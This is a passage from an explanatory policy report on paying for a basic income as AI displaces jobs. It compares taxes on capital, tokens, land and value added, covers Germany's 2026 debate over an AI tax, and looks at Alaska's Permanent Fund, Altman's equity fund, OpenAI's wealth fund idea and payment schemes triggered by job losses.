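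A tax on computing hardware or robots is a narrower capital tax. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid it while people remain the main consumers, because it makes useful equipment more expensive. Governments could instead require companies to buy permits before building robots or data centres, and could pay the proceeds to citizens. Growiec and colleagues think this would be harder to evade than a later tax, especially if governments closely monitored the places where companies could build.

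Several American proposals would instead tax AI usage by the token, the small piece of text that AI companies use to measure and bill their services. Critics quoted by Wossnig point out that each company defines its own tokens, and that the price per token has fallen about 200-fold a year. A €1 tax on tokens that cost €10 is 10% of their price, but after a 200-fold fall the same tokens would cost 5 cents and the tax would be 20 times their price.

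A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid that problem. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed 10%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 3% of revenue from AI usage. Korinek and Lockwood would tax private use but exempt businesses, much as VAT does, so that the tax doesn't discourage companies from using AI in production.

Growiec and colleagues doubt that an AI usage tax would keep raising revenue. A few companies now own the leading models, so the tax would initially fall on a small, rich group. But software is easy to copy, and they expect its share of national income to shrink towards zero as it becomes abundant. A basic income that depended on this tax would then lose its funding.

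#### Land

Land is the hardest of these to hide or move, and taxing it does not reduce the supply, but tax offices would have to separate the value of a plot from that of the buildings on it. Less than 5% of income comes from land and other natural resources, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite. Even a tax that took all of that income would pay for only about a sixth of a poverty-line basic income.

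Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to monopoly profits, which a government could tax heavily without discouraging useful investment. But these profits are hard to tell apart from the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

### Linking the payment to output or capital income

Iran's payment lost most of its value because it stayed the same while prices rose. A basic income that rose with prices would avoid this, but in a fast-growing economy people who relied on it would still fall further behind everyone else. The main EU scenario shows how much the method of adjustment matters for a payment that starts at €500 a month.

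| Payment linked to | Monthly payment afterwards, in constant prices |
|---|---|
| Prices | €500 |
| Wages | €514 |
| Output | €562 |
| Capital income | €615 |

Growiec and colleagues discuss linking the payment to output or to capital. They favour linking it to capital income and funding it with a capital tax. The tax rate could then stay constant, because revenue and spending would grow together. In this scenario, if a wage tax funded a payment linked to output, revenue would grow by 2.8% and spending by 12.3%, so the tax rate would have to keep rising.

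If the payment is linked to capital income, it might shrink just as more people lose their jobs, because profits tend to fall in recessions. Averaging profits over several years or building up a reserve in good years would help. Growiec and colleagues also expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases, so writing the link into law would not secure it permanently.

### When AI profits go abroad

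The main EU scenario assumes EU residents own all the capital. Many leading AI companies are American, so Bastani and colleagues also simulate a case in which foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds. The deficit then rises by 2.9 points of value added, even if public services stay fixed, because the new income leaves the EU before residents can spend it or pay tax on it. If governments taxed capital income where companies use the capital, the deficit would rise by only 0.8 points, or 0.2 with fixed services.

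This income is difficult to tax because much of it goes abroad as a business expense. Suppose a British insurer replaces staff who cost £1 million a year with an American AI service that costs £600,000. Taxes take about a third of labour costs on average in rich countries, and at that rate the government loses about £330,000. The insurer's profit rises by £400,000, which brings in £100,000 at a corporate tax rate of 25%. The insurer deducts the £600,000 fee as a cost, so it pays no British corporate tax on that amount, and the American company's profit from the service arises in the United States.

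Wossnig finds that taxes on corporate profits, robots and AI usage would largely miss such fees. A digital services tax on what foreign companies earn from local customers would cover them, as would a withholding tax on payments that cross the border. In the example, a 10% withholding tax would raise £60,000, which together with the corporate tax would replace about half of the lost revenue. The American company might raise its price to cover the withholding tax.

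The profits from foreign AI equal about an eighth of output in Wossnig's main simulation, and a quarter or more if AI companies gain more power over prices. These shares are assumptions, so the simulation is better evidence about which taxes work than about how much they would raise. A tax on residents' wealth, for instance, would miss these profits whatever their size, because the owners live abroad.

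The United States could tax the owners of its AI companies at home, whereas a country that imports AI could lose as many jobs and have far less to tax. The importing country as a whole would have less income to share, although Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within it might look lower because the richest winners would live abroad.

### Why a basic income might not slow automation

Even a well-funded basic income might not reduce the number of jobs that companies automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms automate too much because each keeps the savings while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

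Suppose a firm saves €70 by replacing a worker who costs €100 with AI that costs €30. The worker recovers €30 of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, so their income falls by €70. If they normally spend half of any income on the industry's products, the industry loses €35 in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only €3.50 of that, so it compares its €70 saving with a loss of €3.50 rather than the full €35.

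Each further task is harder to automate, so firms stop at some point. In this example, they automate almost twice as much as would maximise their combined profits, and both workers and owners end up poorer. A firm that understands the problem cannot solve it alone, because if it holds back, it still loses sales when its rivals lay off workers, and it gets none of the savings from automating.

A basic income raises living standards and adds to every firm's sales, but it adds the same amount whether or not a particular firm automates, so the firm still compares €70 with €3.50. A percentage tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because the choice that earns more before the tax also earns more after it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. In this example the tax would be €31.50, the part of the lost sales that falls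 on other firms.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. Its basic version has a single industry of identical firms with fixed wages, and the owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Excessive automation persists when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions, but it disappears if displaced workers soon earn as much as before. A government or central bank that kept total spending steady might also weaken the effect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that their result concerns an equal payment funded from general revenue, not every kind of basic income.

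The automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose also conflicts with Korinek and Lockwood's advice to avoid taxing robots that companies use in production. Korinek and Lockwood assume that companies would invest the right amount without a tax, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that competition already leads companies to automate too much. Both pairs could be right, but about different industries, which would make a single tax rate on all robots hard to justify.

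Support that goes only to displaced workers reduces the problem in their model, because it replaces some of the lost spending. This is a reason to be cautious about cancelling unemployment benefits to fund a basic income, which does not rise when someone loses a job. If those benefits provided €20 of the €30 that the worker recovered, ending them would raise the industry's lost sales from €35 to €45 for each automated job. The firm that automated the job would bear only €1 of the extra €10.

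## Germany in 2026: a wage-funded welfare state debates basic income

Germany funds most of its pensions, unemployment benefits and health care from contributions on wages. *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (Cornelißen, 2026), an opinion article on a German AI site, puts these contributions at about 42% of gross pay, up to an earnings ceiling. Employers and workers each pay roughly half, so on a salary of €4,000 a month, each pays about €840 and the job costs the employer about €4,840. If the employer replaces the worker with software, the insurance funds lose about €1,680 a month, because nobody pays contributions on what software produces.

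In 2026 several ministers began to discuss this problem in public, and a few of them mentioned basic income.

### What ministers said

Germany's government is a coalition of conservatives (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD). In March the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger of the CDU, said an unconditional basic income could become part of the answer to AI's upheaval of the labour market. On 13 October he told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that the term was too loaded and he would stop using it. He would still re-examine the concept closely, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*.

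In the same interview he said, "We have to tax the extremely high revenue from this technology." He wanted to use the money to retrain people and move them into other work, such as skilled trades or care. He did not propose spending it on a basic income.

He retreated the same day. "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes," he told the broadcasters RTL and ntv, though he did not rule out a later tax. Cornelißen notes that he gave no rate, tax base or timetable.

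At the end of October, Karin Prien, the family minister and a deputy leader of the CDU, backed a tax on revenue made with AI. Katherina Reiche, the CDU economy minister, wanted companies to adopt AI before the state taxed it. The coalition had no concrete plans, according to SecurityDog's summary, *Ministerin Prien spricht sich für eine KI-Steuer aus, die Union ist uneins* (2026).

On 2 November a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether Germany would need a basic income if AI took people's jobs. Merz replied that he had always been rather reserved about the idea and saw its "many disadvantages". But he added that AI would change work "so fundamentally that we will have to think about many of these aspects" in the next few years. He neither endorsed a basic income nor ruled one out. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) took his answer as a hint of sympathy, because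 the CDU usually rejects the idea outright.

Supporters of basic income sometimes overstate what Merz has said. In *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*, an article for BIEN, Mureithi (2026) says Merz acknowledged that basic income "deserves serious consideration".

According to Jirmann and Hauser (2026), in *Debatte*, by 21 November the SPD finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, wanted officials to examine the proposals for an AI tax, while Merz and Reiche still opposed one. *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026) reports that Wildberger called the tax a long-term option that month and said companies first had to put AI to use.

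### What the constitution protects

Roughly half of the 42% pays for health insurance and long-term care, which a basic income would not replace. Pensions take 18.6% of pay and unemployment insurance 2.6%. A replacement plan would have to deal with the following cash benefits.

| Benefit | What it pays now | Constitutional position |
|---|---|---|
| State pension | About €40 a month for each year on the average wage, so about €1,800 after 45 years | Protected as property |
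| Unemployment benefit | 60% of former take-home pay (67% for parents), usually for up to a year and longer for older workers | Protected as property |
| Means-tested minimum | €563 a month for a single adult, plus reasonable rent and heating | Parliament can redesign it but must guarantee a decent minimum |
| Child benefit | €259 a month for each child | Parliament can redesign it but must leave families enough to live on |

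The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1980 that pension rights count as property under Article 14 of the constitution, and in 1986 it applied the same reasoning to unemployment insurance. The protection covers rights that belong to one person, rest on that person's own contributions and help secure a livelihood. Parliament can still reduce these rights if it has a good reason and the cut is proportionate, as when it raised the pension age to 67. But cancelling forty years of pension rights in return for a flat payment would almost certainly fail in court. The US Supreme Court decided in *Flemming v. Nestor* that American workers have no such protection.

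Tax-funded benefits do not count as property. However, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2010 that human dignity and the principle of the welfare state entitle everyone to a minimum that lets them meet their physical needs and take some part in social life. A basic income of €563 a month could therefore replace the basic allowance, but the government would still have to help people who could not otherwise pay their rent.

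Parliament has more freedom with people who have not yet paid contributions. It could enrol new workers in a basic income and let existing pension rights run out, much as Browne and Immervoll suggested for other countries. But today's contributions, about €300 billion a year, pay for today's pensions. As fewer workers contributed, the government would have to fund pensions from other sources for decades.

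### What a German basic income might cost

The finance ministry's scientific advisory board, a group of academic economists, concluded in 2021 that Germany could not finance a basic income high enough to live on. Schleswig-Holstein's government once suggested paying adults in its state €1,000 a month and children €500. Paying the same amounts across Germany would cost about €920 billion gross a year, or a fifth of GDP.

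A partial basic income would be cheaper. Suppose the government paid €563 a month to each of the roughly 51 million people aged 18 to 64 and kept pensions, unemployment insurance, child benefit and help with rent. The gross cost would be about €345 billion. Ending the basic allowance for the roughly four million adults on the means-tested minimum would save at most €27 billion. Total wages are about €2 trillion, so raising the other €318 billion would take a flat wage tax of about 16%. Workers would pay this on top of their present taxes and contributions.

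| Person, amounts per year | Basic income | Lost benefit | New tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earnings, on the means-tested minimum | €6,756 | €6,756 | €0 | €0 |
| Earns €30,000 | €6,756 | €0 | €4,800 | +€1,956 |
| Earns €60,000 | €6,756 | €0 | €9,600 | −€2,844 |

Workers would break even at about €42,200. The poorest claimants would gain no money, but they would no longer have to prove need for this part of their income. People with no earnings and no benefits, such as those whose spouses earn too much for them to qualify, would gain the full €6,756.

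This calculation assumes that nobody works less because of the tax and that wages stay at their current level. If automation cut total wages by a fifth, the rate would have to rise from 16% to 20% to fund the same payment.

### 800,000 jobs in fifteen years

Andrea Nahles, who heads the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over the next 15 years and create a similar number. Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya’da yapay zekanın 15 yılda 800 bin işi değiştirmesi bekleniyor* (2026) summarises the newspaper interview in which she gave the estimate. She expects business services and analytical jobs in banks and insurers to be hit hardest, and skilled trades to fare better.

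That averages about 53,000 lost jobs a year. Nahles also says that unemployment has risen by 580,000 since 2022 and that Germany loses a net 500,000 workers a year as its population ages. She expects a shortage of skilled workers to be the country's biggest labour market problem in five years. On these figures, Germany would have more reason to retrain people than to pay everyone a basic income.

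The effect on contributions depends on what the new jobs pay. If all 800,000 lost jobs had paid €4,000 a month and nothing replaced them, the insurance funds would lose about €16 billion a year. If the same number of new jobs replaced them at 20% lower pay, the loss would be €3.2 billion. The system collects several hundred billion euros a year, so it could absorb either loss.

Recent data are consistent with a slow start. The agency's research institute, IAB, found no general fall in employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but a small and growing negative link between exposure and employment for young workers (*KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen*). Nahles reports that training places fell by 6% this year while applications rose, and that graduates take longer to find a first job. She partly blames the weak economy.

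Fifteen years is a long time in AI, though, and the estimate is of little help in predicting what would happen if most of the losses came in the first three years. The new jobs might then arrive too late for the people who needed them. A 50-year-old insurance analyst who was laid off would get unemployment benefit for at most 15 months, then depend on the means-tested minimum.

### The dispute over taxing AI revenue

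Cornelißen objects that nobody can say what counts as AI revenue. In a few years almost all software will contain an AI model, so tax offices and companies would argue endlessly about which part of a sale to tax. The tax would also hit the European AI companies that Wildberger wants to promote. Experts interviewed in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (Kipper, 2026) warned that the tax would threaten small and medium-sized firms, harm German competitiveness and fail to address the real cause of the welfare state's troubles.

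The objection about small firms is plausible if providers pass the tax on in their prices. It is weaker against a low rate, but a low rate would not fund much. Paying every resident €100 a month would cost €100 billion a year. A 10% tax would raise that only if AI revenue in Germany reached €1 trillion, more than a fifth of GDP.

Cornelißen proposes a levy on value added instead, meaning wages plus profits. For example, two companies might each add €10 million of value, but one pays €8 million in wages and makes €2 million in profit, while the other does the reverse. With employer contributions at 21% of wages, the first pays €1.68 million and the second €420,000. A levy of 10.5% on wages and profits would raise the same total, but each company would pay €1.05 million. Cornelißen would also charge a higher rate where profits are large compared with staff costs.

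The plan exempts companies with low revenue or value added, not those with few employees. If the exemption depended on staff numbers, a law firm that cut its staff from 60 to 20 could escape the levy by automating. Cornelißen also rejects a charge on job cuts, because it would end once the smaller workforce became normal and would never apply to a start-up that had few staff from the beginning.

This avoids having to define AI, but it might miss foreign providers. Cornelißen accepts that exempt firms would pay nothing when they replaced staff with software, and expects the software companies and data centres to pay instead. Many of those companies are American and could book their profits outside Germany. A levy that replaced workers' own contributions might also weaken the constitutional protection of the benefits it funded, because that protection depends on what each person has paid in.

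Julia Jirmann, a tax specialist at the campaign group Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, gives priority to the foreign profits. In a debate with Max Hauser, an editor at the magazine Surplus, she rejects an AI tax and calls for international rules against profit shifting, a tax on excess profits and a tax on billionaires. Hauser replies that an AI tax would make sense as a tax on automation. This tax would fall on companies that replace workers with software, wherever the software came from, but officials would have to decide which jobs it had replaced.

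The SPD's members of parliament came close to the value-added idea in September. In their paper, which Cornelißen quotes, they warn that wage tax revenue may fall as machines take over tasks. They want all working people, and other sources of income and value creation, to contribute more to the welfare state, but they leave the type of tax and the rate open.

The coalition has already faced a small version of the problem with local business tax. When a company has several sites, the tax is divided among the municipalities according to the wages paid in each, so a data centre with few staff brings its town very little revenue. In July the coalition agreed to change this rule for data centres.

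### Growth first, redistribution later

Wildberger says that retraining and rebuilding the labour market need money, which has to come from growth, and that Merz agrees. There is a reasonable case for putting growth first. Only a quarter of German companies use AI, according to Nahles, so a tax would raise little now and might deter some of the others from adopting it. Employment has also not collapsed.

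Growth helps only if the government can tax it. German social contributions are tied to wages, and in the EU simulation by Bastani and colleagues, wages grew far more slowly than output.

Waiting also leaves the government less time to prepare. Ministers would have to choose a tax base, agree rules with other countries and decide what happens to existing benefits. They can do this before AI brings any growth, and without taxing companies that are just starting to use it. Germany's payment system is further along than Britain's, because residents have to register their address and receive a tax number for life, and the federal tax office has begun linking those numbers to bank accounts.

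Wildberger's plan sets no date for "later", and he has not said how much growth would be enough. In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary on the digital summit where Merz spoke, Leisegang (2026) complains that the government talked about growth and the use of data and missed the chance to discuss how society should regulate AI.

Supporters of basic income want the opposite order. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, a German group that promotes it, argues that people should have a secure income before a labour market crisis begins, and Mureithi agrees. Neither explains how to pay for it in the meantime. If Germany introduced even the €563 payment today, most of the money would have to come from existing incomes, because AI has not yet produced the extra income. Ministers who wait for growth could spare workers much of that 16% tax, but only if they have found a way to tax AI profits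 by the time they arrive.

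## Paying from a fund: Alaska's dividend and shares in AI companies

A government that owned a large enough pool of investments could pay a basic income from the returns, without raising the money in taxes every year. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a small dividend from such a pool, which it built with oil money. Sam Altman and OpenAI have suggested similar payments based on shares in companies, including those that develop AI.

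### How Alaska saves its oil money

In 1976, as Alaska prepared to open a pipeline from its largest oil field, voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. The state must deposit at least a quarter of its royalties and similar income from oil and minerals in the fund. It can spend the investment earnings but not the deposits. The first deposit was $734,000, and by mid-2026 the fund had grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

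Alaska paid the first dividend in 1982, six years after the amendment. The legislature had wanted to pay people more the longer they had lived in the state, but the US Supreme Court rejected that plan, so everyone received the same $1,000. Adults and children who have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year can apply, whatever their income. The main exclusions are people with recent criminal convictions.

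The dividend was $1,702 in 2024, including an energy rebate, and $1,000 in 2025. In 2026 it is $1,200, including $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). That is $100 a month, a tenth of what Andrew Yang proposed.

Alaska's dividend is a very small partial basic income, and it replaces no existing benefit. Because federal rules can count it as income, some people could lose their food stamps or disability payments for a few months. The state runs a "hold harmless" programme that makes up for those losses.

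### Dividends or public services

Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and the fund has become its main source of money for public services. In the year to June 2026, the fund sent the state $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the revenue lawmakers can spend as they choose. Nearly 600,000 people qualified for this year's dividend, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Paying them $1,200 each costs about $720 million, less than a fifth of the $3.8 billion.

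State law still contains a formula that would give residents roughly half of the fund's average earnings over five years. But the legislature has set the dividend in budget negotiations since 2017, as Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explains. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature could do this. In 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 per person and lawmakers approved $1,000. After inflation, this was the smallest dividend in the state's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

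The formula would have paid about $3,900 again in 2026. Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, calls the $1.8 billion shortfall in what the state paid a tax, and cites the economist Matthew Berman's view that it is an extremely regressive one. A family of four loses $10,800 whatever its income, which is 27% of a $40,000 income but 2.7% of a $400,000 income. Cutting schools or health care to pay a larger dividend would also hurt poorer families. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether Alaska should bring back the income tax it abolished in 1980.

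Politics affects the amount in other ways too. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). They can also neglect the fund itself. It earned $8.2 billion in the year to June 2026, but for the second year running the state moved none of the earnings into the protected part to make up for inflation (Alaska News, *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion*, 2026).

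### What the dividend did to employment

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) studied the dividend's effect on work in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. Employment in Alaska did not fall behind the mix afterwards, as it should have if the dividend had discouraged people from having a job. The share of people working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

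Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people wanted to work less, but that others spent their dividends locally and so created jobs. But Alaska's dividend has usually been worth only $1,000 to $2,000 a year. A payment of $12,000 would give people far more reason to cut their hours or stop working. Alaska's economy also follows the oil price, so it is hard to find a closely matching state.

### Altman's tax in shares

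Altman (2021) proposed an "American Equity Fund" in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain value would give the fund 2.5% of their market value each year in newly issued shares. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value each year in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive the same amount of money and shares from the fund.

A company could pay this tax in shares rather than cash, so its existing shareholders would own a slightly smaller part of it each year. They would hold 97.5% of the company after one year and about 78% after ten. They could still become richer if the company grew fast enough, so Altman wants the rate to stay well below companies' average growth.

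He estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. The calculation is as follows:

1. American companies were worth about $50 trillion in 2021 and private land about $30 trillion.
2. Both double within ten years, to $160 trillion in total.
3. The tax itself lowers these values by 15%, to $136 trillion.
4. A 2.5% tax on that raises $3.4 trillion a year.
5. Dividing this among 250 million adults gives $13,600 each.

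Without the doubling, the payment would be $6,800. About five eighths of it would be in shares, so people who needed money for rent would have to sell them. Altman would forbid people to sell or borrow against future payments, but would not stop them from selling shares they had already received. Growiec and colleagues warn that schemes that give everyone a share of capital lose their effect on inequality if people can transfer their holdings.

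Altman's calculation pays out each year's revenue immediately, so although he calls this a fund, it is closer to an annual wealth tax than to Alaska's savings fund. One advantage is that citizens would not have to wait decades for the fund to grow. But the full tax rate would apply only once the economy had grown by 50% after the law passed. The last 50% increase before the essay took 13 years, though Altman expected AI to make the next one much faster.

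Altman also anticipated some ways companies might avoid the tax. If a company moved abroad, the government could still tax it according to how much of its revenue came from the United States. Large private companies could postpone payment until they listed on the stock market. He thought a bigger problem was that companies might pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it.

Sam Altman's essay "Moore's Law for Everything" doesn't say which existing benefits would end. Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate, so that people could not keep voting themselves more money. Alaska's experience suggests that the payment needs protection too, because lawmakers may cut it to fund other things.

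### OpenAI's fund and the 5% stake

OpenAI included a "Public Wealth Fund" among 20 policy ideas in April 2026. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* describes a national investment fund that would let all citizens share in growth from AI. In the longer version, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would buy a range of long-term investments in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens.

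This is closer to Alaska's fund than Altman's plan was, but OpenAI doesn't specify a tax rate or payment amount, and leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide where the starting money would come from. Tech Policy Press criticised the mechanisms as vague. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its own ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". It also recommends ensuring that unemployment insurance, food stamps and Social Security work properly, so the fund would add to those programmes rather than replace them.

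In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary, and the two sides have not announced a deal. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* says that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% as well, and argues that 5% is too little.

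The government already owns shares in chipmakers, mining firms and quantum computing companies. Fortune (2026) reports that it would probably need permission from Congress to hold donated AI shares. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would make the transfer compulsory and increase it to half of each major AI company's stock.

### How much these stakes would pay

The United States has roughly 270 million adults. Paying each $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion annually. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need to hold $81 trillion to cover this, or $300,000 for every adult. That is about 880 times the size of Alaska's fund and 40 times that of Norway's, the largest in the world.

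Alaska has saved about $153,000 for each person who receives its dividend. Even if the state stopped spending the fund's earnings on services, a 4% payout would give each recipient about $6,100 a year. After half a century of saving oil revenue, a state with few people could therefore fund about half of a $12,000 basic income.

The AI stakes would pay far less. Investors recently valued OpenAI at a reported $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

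| Public stake | Value | Value per adult | Yearly payment per adult at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $231 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $137.5 billion | $509 | $20 |
| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.375 trillion | $5,093 | $204 |

Even if a fund owned half of both companies, their combined value would have to rise almost 60-fold before the stake could pay each adult $12,000. The 4% is also generous for now. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules and has agreed to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years. A fund holding Anthropic shares would have to sell some each year to pay anybody. Selling OpenAI shares would be harder, because the company does not plan to list until next year.

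### How productive AI would have to become

A government could also claim part of AI profits through taxes, licence fees or a mixture of taxes and ownership. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI must become before the public share could fund $12,000 a year for each American adult, which he puts at 11% of GDP. With his central assumptions, the threshold is approximately:

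*γ* = 3.67 × [*b* / (*p*(1 − *c*))]^0.66

- *γ* is how many times more productive AI must be than today's automation, on tasks that machines can do.
- *b* is the cost of the payment as a share of GDP, here 0.11.
- *p* is the share of AI profits that the public receives.
- *c* is the share of AI income that goes on running costs such as computing and safety.

Nayebi sets *c* at 0.60, based on outside estimates of OpenAI's costs, and *p* at 0.145, the average share of profits that American companies pay in federal tax. Of every $100 of AI income, $60 covers costs and the government gets $5.80 of the remaining $40, which makes the threshold 5.6. If the public received a third of the profits, it would get about $13 and the threshold would fall to 3.2. For a smaller payment costing 5% of GDP, the thresholds would be 3.3 and 1.9 respectively.

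By the same formula, taking all the profits would lower the threshold for the full payment only to about 1.6. Nayebi concludes that raising the public share from low to moderate helps most, and that governments do not need to nationalise AI companies.

The 3.67 figure also depends on the assumptions that machines can do 42% of tasks, that this share never grows, and that AI creates no new kinds of work. The remaining human tasks are assumed to be hard to replace, so they hold back the economy even when AI becomes very productive. The country is also assumed to save 22% of its output, and its stock of equipment is assumed to have had time to adjust. Changing only the assumptions about running costs moves the 5.6 figure to between 4.8 and 7.6.

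Nayebi presents this as a test of institutions, not a forecast. The model requires tracking AI productivity on the same set of tasks in each industry over time, which nobody yet does. The calculation also leaves out the wage taxes governments would lose as AI replaced workers. The true threshold for a new payment could therefore be higher, unless AI also became able to do many more tasks.

### The case for starting early

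A fund takes a long time to become useful. Suppose the United States put $300 billion a year into one, about 1% of its GDP, and reinvested returns of 4% above inflation. The table shows what the fund could pay each adult once the government stopped adding money, if the number of adults stayed at 270 million.

| Years of saving | Size of fund | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.6 trillion | $530 |
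| 20 | $8.9 trillion | $1,320 |
| 30 | $16.8 trillion | $2,490 |
| 50 | $45.8 trillion | $6,790 |

The fund would take about 63 years to reach $81 trillion, or about 35 years with returns of 10% a year. If AI displaced many workers within the next decade, they would need another source of income. This delay is an argument against relying on a fund, but also a reason to start one soon.

Shares may also get more expensive. Buying 1% of OpenAI would cost $12.5 billion at its latest valuation, and $125 billion if the company became ten times as valuable. But today's prices already include the growth that investors expect from AI companies, so a government that bought now could lose money if profits turned out lower.

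Growiec and colleagues cite a stronger argument, that shared ownership works as insurance. If AI moves income from workers to owners, the fund gains while wages fall. Payments would rise with the value of capital without a special rule, and the government might avoid high capital taxes that drive investment abroad. Ownership could also help countries that import AI. Germany would find it difficult to tax an American company's profits, but a German fund could buy the company's shares once it was listed.

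### Depending on AI profits

Share prices can change quickly. OpenAI's reported value was $852 billion when its talks with the government became public, according to TechSpot, and $1.25 trillion four months later. It could just as easily fall by the same amount. Futurism objects that a wealth fund would tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts.

Basing payouts on a fund's average value over several years softens the effect of a brief fall. Suppose a fund worth 100 pays out 5% of its average value over five years, much as Alaska now limits what it takes from its fund. If the fund lost 40% in one year, the payout would drop only from 5 to 4.6. If the fund stayed at 60, the payout would shrink to 3 over five years. Holding many kinds of investments, as OpenAI suggests, reduces the risk but also weakens the insurance against AI taking workers' income.

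Dependence could affect regulation as well. Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in the outcome when it decided whether to restrict the release of one of the company's models. Competition policy poses the same conflict of interest. In Nayebi's model, AI can fund a basic income sooner when a few companies dominate the market, because their profits are larger. Nayebi warns that this concentration could still hurt the public through higher prices and fewer alternatives. But a government that relied on those profits to pay a basic income might be reluctant to break up the companies.

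Scott Stanford complains in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* that the current proposals all leave the shares in AI companies with the government. Citizens would then depend on politicians to pass the money on, as Alaskans do. An independent fund with a fixed payout rule would protect them better, though Alaska's dividend formula did not bind later legislatures. Giving people their own shares would be harder to reverse, but those who lost their jobs might have to sell when prices were low.

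## Laws that would start payments when job losses reach a set level

A public fund takes decades to build, and a large basic income introduced now would have to come out of today's wages and profits. Legislators could instead pass the law now but delay payments until a trigger indicates that people need them. A trigger is a measured condition written into the law, such as unemployment above 10% for three months in a row.

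Such a law has some political appeal because people who disagree about AI could all vote for it. Those who expect few job losses can assume that the payments will never start, while those who expect many would get a plan that doesn't rely on Congress acting quickly in a crisis. But the law helps only if it uses the right measure and a sensible threshold.

### A tax that waits for a crisis

Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes an index of job disruption for the United States. It adds up unemployment, underemployment and the loss of buying power in wages:

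*J* = (100 − *E*) + (*U6* − *U3*) + 2(*P* − *W*)(*E*/100)

- *E* is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job.
- *U3* is the official unemployment rate.
- *U6* is a wider rate that adds people who want a job but have recently stopped looking, and part-time workers who want full-time hours.
- *P* is the yearly rise in consumer prices, and *W* is the yearly rise in wages.

Mills prefers the employment rate to the official unemployment rate because the official rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. In a normal year, about 80% of the age group has a job, the two unemployment rates are 3 points apart, and wages grow one point faster than prices. The formula then gives about 21, close to Mills's baseline of 22.

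The plan's tax starts once the index has stayed above 37 for six straight months, and could stop when the index falls below about 33. If nothing else changed, the employment rate would have to drop from 80% to about 65% for the index to reach 37, leaving roughly 20 million more people in this age group without a job.

The tax is a version of Altman's levy on company shares. Each point above 22 raises the quarterly tax by 0.01% of a company's value, so the quarterly rate is 0.15% at the threshold. Mills suggests a cap of 0.49%. A fund sells the shares and pays 60% of the money to adults. It gives 30% to the federal government to replace lost tax revenue and keeps 10%.

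In Mills's main scenario, the tax starts in 2032. By 2050, 70% of working-age adults have no job and each adult receives $13,630 a year. The first payments would be far smaller. Mills assumes that companies are worth $96 trillion in 2032 and pay 0.176% of that value each quarter, which raises about $676 billion a year. Sharing 60% of this revenue among 270 million adults would give each about $1,500 a year, or $125 a month, at a time when the labour market would be worse than it was after the 2008 financial crisis. Mills would allow the fund to pay only people on low incomes, which would make the payments larger but bring back means tests.

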